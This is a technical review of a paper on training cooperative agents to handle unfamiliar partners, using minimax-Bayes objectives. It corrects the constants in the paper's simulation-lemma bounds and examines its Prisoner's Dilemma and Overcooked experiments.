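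The number of groups can be much smaller than the number of partners in a net. In one of the paper's test games, two players earn a reward by reaching the same corner of a grid at the same time. There are infinitely many ways to choose a corner at random, but a minimum coverage set has only four members, one for each corner. In another game, where the players collect three objects together, a minimum coverage set has six members, one for each order of collection.

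In the matching game, some partners in the same group are not close, and some close partners are in different groups.

| A-probabilities of the two partners | Scenario distance | Same best response? | Difference in utility when always playing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.55 | 0.10 | Yes | 0.05 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.04 | No | 0.02 |
| 1.00 and 0.51 | 0.98 | Yes | 0.49 |
| 1.00 and 0.00 | 2.00 | No | 1.00 |

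Sharing a best response therefore does not guarantee a minimum utility. The grouping can support a guarantee about regret, under a strong condition: an agent has zero regret with every possible partner if it knows from the start which group its partner belongs to and plays the matching response. Rahman and colleagues accordingly assume a component that accurately infers the partner's policy. But inference takes time, and the agent may be unable to recover from mistakes it makes in the meantime. In Loftin and Oliehoek's game, one mismatch permanently prevents the agent from getting the higher reward.

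Finding the groups is also difficult. If there are finitely many states and actions, the deterministic policies form a finite coverage set, and a developer could in principle discard those that are not needed, but the set is usually too large for this. Rahman and colleagues instead train a fixed number of partners, each with its own response. Each response must earn more with its own partner than with any other partner, and more than any other response earns with that partner. Their method found all four corners, but only four or five of the six collection orders.

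Earlier methods reward partners for doing well with their own response and badly with everyone else's, which can leave out whole groups of partners. In a version of the corner game, meeting at corner A or B gives players 10 points, meeting at C or D gives 8, and some combinations of different corners still give 6. Rahman and colleagues show that a population with two partners for A and two for B always scores higher on these methods' objectives than one with a partner for each corner. An agent trained on the higher-scoring population never learns to meet anyone at C or D.

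A diverse training population is not necessarily a net, because diversity depends on the distances among training partners rather than the distance from nature's partners to the training set. For example, one partner who always plays A and one who always plays B are as diverse as two partners can be, but a partner who flips a coin between them is still at distance 1 from both. *JaxAHT* (2026), a library of ad hoc teamwork methods, also distinguishes broad coverage of behaviour from diversity of best responses.

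### Checking closeness before deployment

Whether Σ is an ε-net depends on S, which the developer usually does not know. A developer who controls the partners can guarantee that Σ is an ε-net, for example by admitting to a warehouse only robots whose action probabilities stay within a set tolerance. If the partners are programs and the game is small, the developer can also compute the distance directly.

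With human partners, the developer has to estimate action probabilities from recorded behaviour. With two actions, it takes about 400 observations of a state to estimate a partner's action distribution in that state to within 0.1 in L1 distance with 95% confidence. If the state comes up once in 10,000 steps, the developer needs about four million steps of recording. States that never come up in the recordings are a bigger problem, because the partner might do anything there and the scenario distance depends on the largest difference over all states.

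Statistical tests can compare two scenarios without estimating every probability. If neither the agent nor the partner has memory, the states of the game form a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the next state depends only on the current one. *Minimax Testing of Identity to a Reference Ergodic Markov Chain* (2019) gives a test that uses one long sequence of states to determine whether an unknown chain is identical to a known one or at least ε away from it. The length required depends only on the known chain, which here would be the game with a training partner. If the chains differ by less than ε, the test may give either answer. It also compares partners only as they play with one particular agent, so it would treat partners as identical if they differ only in states that this agent never reaches.

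It is easier to show that a partner is far away. If always playing A earns 0 with a new partner, that partner must be at least 1.2 from the 0.6 partner, since a smaller distance could not explain the drop in utility. Yuan and colleagues similarly prove that if utility falls below 1 − ε times its previous value, the partners are not ε-similar. They use this result to search for new training partners. Their system looks for partners with whom the current agent does badly, trains the agent with them, and repeats until it finds no more. They search this way because the space of partners is too large to enumerate and they cannot tell in advance how many they will need. Even when the search finds no more partners, it may have missed distant ones. Good results with a new partner do not prove closeness either. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, an agent that always cooperates earns the same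 with two partners who are 2 apart.

A developer who can recruit a random sample of future partners can at least estimate how many are far from Σ. If 100 randomly drawn partners are all within ε of a training partner, the developer can be 95% confident that a future partner has no more than about a 3% chance of being farther away. This result doesn't limit how badly the agent could do with a more distant partner.

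## Bounds on utility and regret in nearby scenarios

Villin and colleagues use four lemmas to connect how partners act, which an ε-net describes, to what the agent will earn with them, which a developer needs to know. Lemma 6.2 bounds how much a policy's utility can change between two nearby scenarios, and Lemma 6.3 does the same for regret. Lemmas 6.4 and 6.5 use these results to give a lower bound on utility and an upper bound on regret for all of nature's scenarios, S. An earlier workshop version from 2024, *A Minimax-Bayes Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, contains the game against nature but no guarantee for scenarios outside training.

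### From a partner's choices to the agent's reward

Take two scenarios, σ and σ′, with one partner each, and suppose the partners are less than ε apart. Fix the state s and the agent's action a. The partner's action b then settles the probabilities of the next state, so a change of partner only changes the weights on the possible values of b:

Σ_s′ |P_σ(s′|s,a) − P_σ′(s′|s,a)| ≤ Σ_b |π(b|s) − π′(b|s)| < ε

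The left-hand side can be much smaller than the right, because two different actions may lead to the same next state. The two sides can also be equal, as with the two crate carriers, who are 0.1 apart. The probabilities that the crate is still in the pair's hands after one step are 1 and 0.95, so the next-state distributions are also 0.1 apart.

The expected reward for the current step changes little for the same reason. Because probabilities sum to 1, an L1 distance of ε means that ε/2 of the probability has moved between actions. If rewards lie between −r_max and r_max, each unit of probability moved changes the expected reward by at most 2r_max, so the total change is at most εr_max. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, the total change is at most εr_max/2.

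The printed proof needs a small repair when there are several partners. It sums the partners' differences over every combination of their actions, so it counts each difference several times. Suppose there are two partners with two actions each, and each partner's probabilities differ from its counterpart's by 0.05 on both actions. The scenario distance is 0.2, but the printed sum runs over four combinations and comes to 0.4. Replacing the partners one at a time avoids this problem. Each replacement shifts the distribution over combinations by at most 0.1, so both together shift it by at most 0.2, as the lemma requires.

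The same argument applies when the agent or its partners have memory, as long as s stands for the complete record of the episode so far.

### Adding up the remaining steps

Let G_k be a bound on the difference in utility when k steps remain. With one step left, only the current reward matters, so G_1 = εr_max. With more steps left, the difference has three sources:

- The current reward differs by at most εr_max.
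- The game may move to a different state. The other k − 1 steps are worth between −(k − 1)r_max and (k − 1)r_max in total, and at most ε/2 of the probability moves, so this adds at most ε(k − 1)r_max.
- Even from the same next state, the partners go on acting slightly differently, which adds at most G_{k−1}.

Together these give G_k = εk·r_max + G_{k−1}. Over an episode of T steps the terms add up to εr_max(1 + 2 + … + T), and therefore

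|U(π,σ) − U(π,σ′)| ≤ g, where g = εT(T + 1)r_max/2

If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, every term halves and g = εT(T + 1)r_max/4. The bound holds for every policy π. It also holds when there are several copies of the agent, because it limits the change in each copy's reward and therefore the change in the average reward across copies.

The square of T appears because the partners can differ at each of T steps, and each difference can affect all later steps. Results of this form, called simulation lemmas, date from 2002, when Kearns and Singh used one to study what happens when an agent plans with an inaccurate model. The same square appears in *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026), where the inaccuracy comes from treating similar states as one.

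### The constant in Lemma 6.2

The printed lemma has εT²r_max/2 in place of εT(T + 1)r_max/2, which is too small by εT·r_max/2. The proof works backwards from the last step, and its induction hypothesis is that the gap at step t is below εr_max(T − t + 1)(T − t)/2. At t = T this is 0, but the proof's own calculation for the last step only shows that the gap is below εr_max. A further εr_max goes missing at each earlier step. There the proof arrives at εr_max times

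1 + (T − t) + (T − t)(T − t − 1)/2

which equals 1 + (T − t + 1)(T − t)/2, but the next line leaves out the 1. Restoring the T missing terms turns the T(T − 1)/2 that the induction gives for a whole episode into T(T + 1)/2.

A two-step game shows that the printed bound can fail. In the starting state, the partner's good action gives a reward of +1 and keeps the game in that state, while its bad action gives −1 and moves the game to a state where the reward is always −1. One partner always takes the good action, and another takes the bad action with probability ε/2, so the two partners are ε apart.

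With the first partner the agent earns 2. With the second it expects 1 − ε in the first step. The game is still in the good state in the second step with probability 1 − ε/2, in which case the agent expects 1 − ε again. Otherwise it expects −1. The expected total is 2 − 3ε + ε²/2, so changing partners lowers it by 3ε − ε²/2. This loss is more than the printed bound of 2ε whenever ε is below 2, and less than the corrected bound of 3ε. For a partner who errs 5% of the time, the loss is 0.295, the printed bound is 0.2 and the corrected bound is 0.3.

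The agent's actions make no difference in this game, whereas Villin and colleagues assume that in every training scenario at least two policies receive different payoffs. Adding an action whose payoff is always −1 satisfies that assumption and leaves the numbers unchanged for an agent that never uses it.

The printed bound can fail even in a single round. If the matching game scored +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, always playing A would give a utility of 0.2 with the 0.6 partner and 0.1 with the 0.55 partner. These partners are 0.1 apart and the utilities differ by 0.1, but the printed bound is only 0.05.

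After the correction, the bound is still proportional to ε and r_max and still grows with the square of T, and for long episodes the two constants are almost the same. When rewards are never negative, the printed bound is correct, because T(T + 1)/4 is never larger than T²/2. This covers both of Villin and colleagues' experiments, since the Prisoner's Dilemma gives rewards between 0 and 5 per round and the cooking game gives 20 for each soup. In February 2025, the preprint's public record listed only the version submitted on the 4th of that month. The workshop version doesn't include the lemma, so it has no alternative constant.

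An independent derivation supports the corrected figure. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, consider a model whose expected rewards are wrong by at most ε_R and whose transition probabilities are wrong by at most ε_T in L1 distance. For rewards between 0 and 1, the standard recursive argument gives a gap of ε_R·T + ε_T·T(T − 1)/4. A change of partner corresponds to ε_R = ε/2 and ε_T = ε, so the gap is εT(T + 1)/4.

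### Why the regret bound is twice as loose

A policy's regret depends on its own utility and on the best utility achievable in the scenario, U*(σ), and a change of partner can affect both. The best policy for σ earns at least U*(σ) − g in σ′, so U*(σ′) cannot be lower than that. The same argument works with the scenarios swapped, so the best achievable utility changes by at most g. The policy's own utility also changes by at most g, and therefore

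|R(π,σ) − R(π,σ′)| ≤ 2g

This is Lemma 6.3. The paper gives the right-hand side as εT²r_max, which carries over the error from Lemma 6.2. The corrected right-hand side is εT(T + 1)r_max.

The agent's utility and the best achievable utility can both change by the maximum amount, g, at the same time. Suppose an agent always plays A in the matching game, and its partner is replaced by another. The first partner plays A with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.45, so they are 0.1 apart and g is 0.05. The agent's utility falls from 0.5 to 0.45, while the best achievable utility rises from 0.5 to 0.55 because always playing B is now the better reply. Regret rises from 0 to 0.1, which is 2g.

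The two utilities often move together, which makes the bound pessimistic. With a partner at 0.55 instead of 0.6, always playing A earns less, as does every other policy that was a best reply before, but A is still the right choice, so regret stays at zero. Lobel and Parr find the same factor of two for an agent that learns the optimal policy in an inaccurate model and then uses it in the real environment. The optimum may be higher in the real environment than in the model, and the learned policy may do worse.

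### A floor and a ceiling on S

Suppose Σ is an ε-net of S. Each scenario σ in S then has some σ′ in Σ less than ε away, and the maximin policy π* satisfies

U(π*,σ) ≥ U(π*,σ′) − g ≥ v − g

The first inequality is Lemma 6.2 and the second is the original floor. Villin and colleagues prove this result, Lemma 6.4, by splitting into cases based on whether the worst scenarios in Σ and S are close to each other, but the direct argument doesn't need the split. Every scenario in S gives the agent at least v − g, so every distribution ν over S does too, even if it puts all its probability outside Σ.

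The minimax-regret policy gets a ceiling in the same way. If its highest regret on Σ is r, its regret in every scenario in S is at most r + 2g. This is Lemma 6.5. (The printed proof has an inequality the wrong way round in both of the cases it considers, but the lemma has it right.)

In the matching game T is 1 and rewards are 0 or 1, so g is ε/2. The halved bound is then exact for the agent that always plays A:

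| Partner in deployment | Distance from the 0.6 partner | Floor on utility | Actual utility | Ceiling on regret | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays A with probability 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Always plays B | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1 |

The theory therefore covers the always-B partner without special treatment. A net wide enough to include this partner exists, but it guarantees only the lowest utility the game allows.

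The argument for the floor applies to any policy, so π* need not be an exact maximin policy. If a policy's lowest utility on Σ is u, its floor on S is u − g. This covers the approximate solutions that gradient methods find. Exact maximin training makes u as large as possible.

Lemma 6.2 deducts the same ε/2 from every policy, which is a weakness when policies differ in how much they depend on their partner. In the matching game, the coin flip earns 0.5 with every partner, so a change of partner doesn't affect its score, but the lemma still applies the deduction. With the original training partners and a net wide enough for the always-B partner, the lemma gives a floor of 0 for always playing A and −0.1 for the coin flip, even though the coin flip is much safer. A developer who can work out how sensitive a particular policy is to its partner may get a better floor than the general one.

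### When the policy is also close to the best possible

A policy with a floor on S may still be a poor choice for S. Let v_S be the highest floor any policy could achieve on S. Lemma 6.4 compares the agent's utility with v, which depends on the training set and may be far below v_S.

This happens when Σ contains difficult scenarios that are unlike any in S. If the always-B partner is added to the original training set and S contains only the 0.9 partner, the maximin policy gets 0.4 less utility than always playing A. Reducing ε does not narrow this difference, because S is already part of Σ.

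To rule this out, Σ must also be close to S: every training scenario needs a scenario in S less than ε away. Consider the policy that secures v_S on S. By Lemma 6.2 it earns at least v_S − g in every training scenario. No policy has a higher minimum on Σ than the maximin policy, so v ≥ v_S − g. Combining this with the floor gives

lowest utility of π* on S ≥ v − g ≥ v_S − 2g

The result improves if all the training scenarios belong to S. A policy's minimum over a subset cannot be lower than its minimum over the whole set, so v ≥ v_S, and the maximin policy is within g of the best possible.

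| How Σ and S are related | Floor of the maximin policy on S | Largest shortfall from v_S |
|---|---|---|
| Every scenario in S is near Σ | v − g | No useful limit |
| Every scenario in S is near Σ, and every scenario in Σ is near S | v − g | 2g |
| Every scenario in S is near Σ, and Σ is part of S | v − g | g |
| Σ is part of S, but some scenarios in S are far from Σ | No useful floor | No useful limit |

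The factor of two is necessary in general. If the only training partner flips a coin, always playing A is one of the maximin policies. With a deployment partner who plays A with probability 0.45, that policy earns 0.45 and the best policy earns 0.55, so the shortfall is 0.1, twice the g of 0.05. For regret the limits are 4g and 2g, since each use of Lemma 6.3 adds twice as much to the bound as a use of Lemma 6.2.

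Robust optimisation, which chooses decisions against the worst case in a set of possibilities, has similar results based on the Hausdorff distance between two sets. This distance is small only if every member of each set has a close neighbour in the other. For any fixed decision, *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity* (2024) bounds the difference between the worst-case costs over two sets of distributions by the Hausdorff distance between the sets. For linear problems, *Stability and Continuity in Robust Linear and Linear Semi-Infinite Optimization* (2015) proves that the best worst-case value and the set of near-optimal decisions change at most in proportion to that distance. A lower bound on utility in deployment requires only that every deployment scenario be close to some training scenario, but a claim of near-optimality also requires every training scenario to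 be close to some deployment scenario.

The two directions also call for different action from the developer. Adding partners to Σ can bring more of S close to Σ, but it cannot raise v, and adding a partner unlike any real one removes the assurance of being near the optimum. A developer who records real partners and trains with exact copies of them knows that Σ is part of S, and only has to check whether the recordings cover enough of S. Partners produced by a training procedure, like those in Villin and colleagues' cooking experiments, give no assurance in either direction.

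### Average utility

The maximin policy's average utility is at least v − g under every distribution on S. A net cannot guarantee more, because it does not limit how common each scenario is. Villin and colleagues point out that the scenarios in S could all be close to the worst ones in the training set.

In the matching game, always playing A averages 0.75 over the two training partners. Suppose the agent is deployed with a thousand different partners, all with A-probabilities between 0.55 and 0.6. The training set is a net for them at any ε above 0.1, even though none of them is near the 0.9 partner. The agent's average may be as low as 0.55, which can't be predicted from its training average. If the thousand partners were all close to the 0.9 partner instead, the same net and the same floor would apply, but the agent would earn about 0.9.

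A high training average is therefore no reason to prefer one policy to another when only a net is available. The policy with the best average on Σ may have a low minimum there, and Lemma 6.2 extends only the minimum to an unknown distribution on S. To extend the average as well, the developer needs some information about how often nature's scenarios occur.

### Long tasks

The crate-carrying example shows how quickly the guarantee weakens as episodes get longer. Each step in which the crate is still held gives a reward of 1. The less steady partner lets go with probability 0.05 per step and is at distance 0.1 from the steadier one. Since rewards are never negative, the halved bound applies.

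| Steps (T) | Earned with the steady partner | Earned with the partner who may let go | Actual loss | Corrected bound, εT(T + 1)/4 | Printed bound, εT²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.3 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 20 | 12.2 | 7.8 | 10.5 | 20 |
| 40 | 40 | 16.6 | 23.4 | 41 | 80 |
| 100 | 100 | 18.9 | 81.1 | 252.5 | 500 |

At 40 steps the corrected bound exceeds the total that the pair can earn, so it guarantees nothing. Lobel and Parr trace this kind of failure to the recursion, which allows a further ε of probability to go astray at every step until more has gone astray than exists. They instead keep track of the overlap, the share of probability on which the two processes still agree. Two partners who are ε apart agree on at least 1 − ε/2 of their probability at each step. After k steps at least (1 − ε/2)^k of the probability is still shared, and only the rest can affect the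 reward. For rewards between 0 and r_max, this gives

loss ≤ r_max × [T − (1 − ε/2) − (1 − ε/2)² − … − (1 − ε/2)^T]

This bound never exceeds the largest possible total, and it equals the actual loss in every row of the table. Lobel and Parr prove that their bound is tight with a nearly identical example, in which one process stays in a rewarding state forever and the other occasionally moves to a worthless one. If rewards can be as low as −r_max, the bound doubles, and in the two-step game it equals 3ε − ε²/2.

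Even the sharper bound reduces the floor on S to zero if the episode is long enough. If the floor on Σ is 60% of the largest possible total and ε is 0.1, this happens at 23 steps with the corrected bound and at 42 with Lobel and Parr's. The crate example rules out a better general formula. With the partner who may let go, the pair's expected total never exceeds 19 however long the episode lasts, so their average reward per step tends to zero.

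The actual loss also grows roughly with the square of T when partners are very close. If the second carrier lets go only once in a thousand steps on average, the expected loss is about 0.21 over 20 steps and 0.81 over 40, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the loss. The growth slows once an early slip becomes likely, because the pair cannot lose the same reward twice.

Longer tasks therefore require a finer net. To limit the loss to 10% of the largest possible total in a task of 1,000 steps, ε must be about 0.0004 under the corrected bound and about 0.00043 under Lobel and Parr's, which is only slightly looser. At ε = 0.0004, a net for all partners with two actions needs about 2,500 members if the game has one state and more than six million if it has two. Checking closeness from recordings also becomes harder, since an estimate accurate to 0.0004 takes about 25 million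 observations of a state.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that improvements have to come from changing what the learner optimises, not from a finer analysis of the gap. This is right for a bound that must cover every game, but a developer who knows more about the particular game can often prove a smaller loss. In the crate example, the expected loss over 20 steps is 7.8 because the mistake cannot be undone. If the pair could pick the crate up again at the next step, each slip would lose only one step's reward, and the expected loss would be 1.

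Regular resets have a similar effect. Suppose a task of 1,000 steps consists of 50 jobs of 20 steps, and neither the state of the game nor the players' memories carry over from one job to the next. The corrected bound at ε = 0.1 is then 50 × 10.5 = 525 out of a possible 1,000, whereas treating the task as a single episode gives about 25,000. Lobel and Parr's bound for the 50 jobs is lower, at about 391.

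The loss also grows more slowly if the total reward is limited, as in a maze that pays 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. For simulated environments, a lemma in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) shows that if each of T simulated steps is wrong by at most δ in total variation, and the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the error from those steps is at most Tδ and never more than 1. Partners who are ε apart in L1 distance are at most ε/2 apart in total variation, so the agent's chance of reaching the goal falls by at most Tε/2. At ε = 0.1, this limit is 0.5 for a maze of 10 steps, but it reaches 1 at 20 steps and then guarantees nothing.

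## Experiments with partners not seen in training

Villin and colleagues tested worst-case training in two games. In a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, they could compute everything exactly and chose how far the test partners could be from the training set. In a cooking game, neural networks learned from images, and the distance between training and test partners is unknown.

Both experiments compare five ways of choosing training partners. The maximin and minimax-regret agents play the game against nature. The uniform agent trains on every training scenario equally often. The self-play agent trains only with copies of itself, and the fictitious-play agent trains with earlier versions of itself, drawn at random from its whole training history. A random policy serves as a reference.

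### Three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma

In each round, both players get 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. One of the nine training partners always cooperates and one always defects. Two play tit-for-tat, copying the agent's last move; one opens with cooperation and the other with defection. Two do the opposite of the agent's last move, again with different openings. One cooperates until the agent defects, one defects until the agent cooperates, and one chooses at random. In a tenth scenario, the agent plays with a copy of itself.

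For the test, Villin and colleagues drew 512 partners at random within ε = 0.5 of the training partners. Each test partner therefore has a training partner whose probability of cooperating differs from its own by less than 0.25 after any history. The test set also includes the scenario in which the agent is paired with its own copy.

| Agent | Average utility, training | Average utility, test | Lowest utility, training | Lowest utility, test | Highest regret, training | Highest regret, test |
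|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 7.69 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 7.96 | 2.26 | 2.78 | 3.79 | 4.35 |
| Uniform | 8.54 | 8.07 | 2.00 | 2.48 | 4.97 | 5.63 |
| Fictitious play | 7.06 | 6.33 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 10.56 | 9.96 |
| Self-play | 7.25 | 6.49 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 10.19 | 9.65 |
| Random | 7.40 | 7.47 | 1.50 | 2.18 | 5.50 | 5.20 |

On the training set, each agent did best on the measure it was trained for, as the theory requires. The uniform agent had the highest average, the maximin agent had the highest floor, and the minimax-regret agent had the lowest worst-case regret. With the test partners, the maximin agent's floor stayed at 3.00, and every other agent's floor rose.

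Those rises come from the sampling. The partner who always defects is the harshest possible one, and its random neighbours are easier to play with because they sometimes cooperate. Each time a neighbour cooperates, the agent earns 4 more in that round, whichever action the agent takes. Every training partner is also within 0.5 of the training set, so an agent's true floor over all partners within that distance cannot be higher than its training floor. For the uniform agent, the true floor is at most 2.00, although the lowest result in the sample was 2.48.

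### What the bound permits

The bound on the loss in utility depends on ε (0.5 here), the number of rounds (3) and the largest reward (5). The guaranteed floor for the test partners is the maximin agent's training floor of 3.00 minus this bound.

| Version of the bound | Permitted loss | Guaranteed floor | ε at which the guaranteed floor reaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 11.25 | −8.25 | 0.133 |
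| Corrected | 15 | −12 | 0.1 |
| Corrected, for rewards that are never negative | 7.5 | −4.5 | 0.2 |
| Lobel and Parr's, for rewards that are never negative | 6.3 | −3.3 | 0.215 |

No player can earn less than 0 in this game, so all four guarantees hold trivially at ε = 0.5. The observed floor of 3.00 therefore doesn't test the bound, since any result would satisfy it. The regret bound also holds trivially, because it allows the minimax-regret agent's worst-case regret to rise by 15, the most a player can earn in three rounds. The observed rise was 0.56.

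The last column shows where the guarantee becomes nontrivial. To guarantee a floor of 2, which is two-thirds of the training floor, the third version of the bound needs an ε of about 0.067. A net that fine covering every possible partner would be impossibly large.

### Why the floor held

The observed floor has a simpler explanation that does not involve distance. This game is one of the exceptions with a global floor. Because the training set includes a partner who always defects, the maximin value is 3, and always defecting guarantees at least that value with any partner.

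However, the agent did not learn to defect unconditionally. The poster for *A Minimax-Bayes Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* gives its action probabilities, rounded to one decimal. The agent defects until its partner first cooperates, then cooperates or defects with equal probability in every later round. This policy also earns at least 3 with every possible partner. If the partner never cooperates, the agent gets 1 in each round. If the partner first cooperates in the first or second round, the agent has at least 5 by the end of that round, so its total stays above 3 even if it earns nothing afterwards. If the partner first cooperates in the third round, the total is 7.

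Villin and colleagues also varied ε, in a single run, and the maximin agent's worst-case score stayed the same throughout. They attribute this to the scenario in which the agent meets its own copy. Both copies defect in all three rounds and earn 3 each, whatever the other test partners are like, so milder partners cannot raise the worst-case score. It cannot fall either, because the policy guarantees at least 3 with every partner. The uniform agent's results fell most as ε grew, while the minimax-regret agent's worst-case regret rose slightly.

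### The price of training against a defector

Nature minimised the agent's utility by choosing the partner who always defects, so the agent almost never encountered cooperation during training. After a cooperative move, the agent therefore cooperates or defects with equal probability, as an untrained policy would. With the partner who cooperates until the agent defects, the agent earns 5 in the first round and an average of 0.5 in each of the other two, for a total of 6. It would earn 7 by always defecting and 13 by cooperating twice and then defecting in the last round.

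Some of this loss is easy to avoid. Defecting in the last round always yields 1 more than cooperating and has no later consequences. Replacing the final coin flip with defection would therefore add 0.5 whenever the partner had cooperated earlier, without lowering the floor.

Villin and colleagues suggest that another policy might match the maximin agent's floor while improving its overall performance and worst-case regret. Overall performance can improve, but worst-case regret cannot if the scenarios include playing with a copy of the agent. To earn 3 with the constant defector, a policy has to defect for as long as its partner does. Two copies of such a policy will always defect against each other and earn 3 each, when they could have earned 12 each by cooperating. Every policy with a floor of 3 therefore has a worst-case regret of at least 9. The minimax-regret agent avoids this by accepting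 a lower floor of 2.26.

### Cooking with unfamiliar partners

Collaborative Cooking is a version of *Overcooked* in the Melting Pot suite. Two players carry tomatoes to a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it, and each gets a reward of 20 per delivery. They see only the part of the kitchen around them. Villin and colleagues used two layouts, Cramped, where players easily get in each other's way, and Circuit, where they can walk around a central counter or pass ingredients across it.

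Each agent learned with ten partners and was tested with ten others, which were trained by the same procedure with a different random seed. The partners learned in separate groups of two, three and five. Each partner had its own weight on the other player's reward, drawn from −0.2 to 1.2, and its own aversion to losses, drawn from 0.1 to 2. To encourage different habits, the training rewarded only the partner who delivered a soup, and gave a small extra reward for putting a tomato in the pot.

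Villin and colleagues then trained the agents for up to 40 million steps and tested them with the ten new partners and in the Melting Pot scenarios for the two kitchens. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes three scenarios for each kitchen: one with a skilled chef, one with a half-trained version of that chef, and one with a partner that never moves. The scores below combine the two kitchens, and the ranges are standard errors over three training runs.

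| Agent | Lowest utility, training | Lowest utility, new partners | Lowest utility, Melting Pot | Highest regret, training | Highest regret, new partners | Highest regret, Melting Pot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 225.3 ± 11.5 | 66.0 ± 6.8 | 224.9 ± 7.1 | 266.0 | 266.4 | 118.0 |
| Minimax regret | 144.3 ± 14.4 | 65.1 ± 16.0 | 148.7 ± 9.1 | 230.7 | 248.2 | 187.1 |
| Uniform | 96.8 ± 13.4 | 33.6 ± 5.9 | 106.3 ± 9.3 | 357.6 | 327.1 | 228.1 |
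| Fictitious play | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 16.7 ± 11.7 | 40.7 ± 16.3 | 483.5 | 369.7 | 294.8 |
| Self-play | 15.7 ± 10.5 | 6.7 ± 3.5 | 29.0 ± 17.4 | 460.8 | 367.5 | 293.4 |

With the new partners, the maximin agent's lowest utility fell by 71%, from the equivalent of about eleven soups to three. This was still about twice the uniform agent's lowest utility, but no better than the minimax-regret agent's. In the Melting Pot scenarios, the maximin agent's lowest utility barely fell.

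The maximin agent's worst-case regret, by contrast, was almost the same with both sets of partners. Some of the new partners may have been worse cooks, with whom no agent could have delivered much. The worst-case figures are not enough to confirm this, because the lowest utility and the highest regret may come from different partners.

### The unknown distance

Villin and colleagues do not report the distance between the two groups of cooking partners, so the fall to 66.0 neither confirms nor refutes the bound. Knowing the distance would hardly have helped, because the corrected bound is very loose. For an episode of 1,000 steps with rewards between 0 and 20, it permits a loss of about five million times ε, which exceeds the observed fall of 159 points for any ε above roughly 0.00003. Separately trained neural networks almost certainly differ by more than that in some situation.

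The stable Melting Pot result is not evidence that the test partners were close to those in training either. DeepMind trained the two chefs by a different method, and the third partner does nothing. The maximin agent may have learned to cook without help, which would explain the result. *Melting Pot 2.0* describes the motionless partner as a test of this ability, since the agent must do every step itself. An agent that can do so is assured a reasonable minimum score with any partner who stays out of its way, much as a defector is assured a minimum payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A partner who moves around and blocks the pot could still reduce the agent's score well below that minimum. Checking this explanation would require results for individual partners.

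A cooking experiment could control ε in much the same way as the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment. If each training partner took a random action with probability 0.01 and otherwise behaved as before, it would stay within 0.02 of its original policy. The bound would still permit a loss of about 100,000 points, far more than anyone can earn, but the measured loss would show how much small changes in a partner affect the agent's performance.

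### Random sampling, estimated regret and three runs

Villin and colleagues restricted nature's choice of prior in the cooking game. They drew a random scenario with probability 0.05 and sampled from nature's prior otherwise, so that they could keep an up-to-date estimate of the agent's utility in every scenario. With ten partners and a copy of the agent, each scenario had at least a 0.45% chance of being drawn.

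This changes the objective slightly, so the agent now maximises 95% of its lowest utility plus 5% of its average utility. Compared with an exact maximin policy, the solution's lowest utility can fall by at most one-nineteenth of the gain in its average utility. For example, if the average rises by 95 points, the lowest utility can fall by no more than 5.

Villin and colleagues describe this sampling only for the cooking game, but it would have been useful in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it would have given the nine scenarios without the constant defector a combined weight of at least 4.5%. That is enough for an exact solver to find a good response to cooperation, but too little to make the agent risk lowering its worst-case score. Cooperating first with the constant defector loses 1 point at a weight of 95.5%, while the other scenarios could return less than 0.7 in total.

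The regret figures also depend on an estimate of the best achievable utility in each scenario. Villin and colleagues obtained this estimate by training a separate agent in each scenario for 10 million steps, a quarter of the number given to the main agents. If that agent falls short of the optimum, the estimated regret is too low. Such errors also lead nature to choose the wrong partners during minimax-regret training, and Villin and colleagues suggest this as one reason the minimax-regret agent did worse overall than the maximin agent.

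The uniform agent was also far from optimal. It averaged 209.7 on the training set, while the maximin agent averaged 266.9. An exact best response to the uniform prior has the highest possible average on that set, so the uniform agent fell at least 57 points short of the optimum. Its poor results with new partners may reflect this shortfall as much as the choice of prior. Villin and colleagues suggest that a shifting prior works like a curriculum and speeds up learning, but Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025) warn in *ROTATE* that worst-case sampling from a fixed set can also stall learning.

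All three runs used the same ten training partners and the same ten test partners, so the standard errors measure only how much results vary when the agent is retrained. They don't measure how much results would vary with another ten test partners, and a minimum over so few scenarios can change a great deal if one difficult partner is added or removed.

The comparison with published Melting Pot agents is even weaker evidence. Three of these agents, trained for a billion steps, had lowest utilities between 0 and 36.1, compared with 224.9 for the maximin agent. But *Melting Pot 2.0* attributes its low cooking scores to training without the usual extra reward for filling the pot. Villin and colleagues used that reward, and their agents also had the ten training partners to learn from.

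### Later tests with new partners

Later work tests agents with several kinds of unfamiliar partner, some more demanding than others. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still counts agents trained by the same method with different seeds as novel partners, though it also recruited 73 people to play with its agents. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) found that most earlier methods did substantially worse in *Overcooked* with partners trained by a different method than with partners that differed only in seed.

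Judged by the maximin agent's floor, Villin and colleagues' new partners were harder than the Melting Pot ones. Given the evidence above, they should have been easier, because they came from the same procedure as the training partners. Knowing how a partner was made is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how it behaves.

Results also depend on the kitchen layout. *OvercookedV2* (2025) found that in Cramped Room, even ordinary self-play agents work almost as well with independently trained partners as with their own. It found a significant gap in Counter Circuit and two other kitchens, and attributes this gap largely to situations the agents had not encountered in training. Villin and colleagues used versions of both Cramped Room and Counter Circuit, so their combined score may reflect a large fall in one kitchen and a small one in the other.

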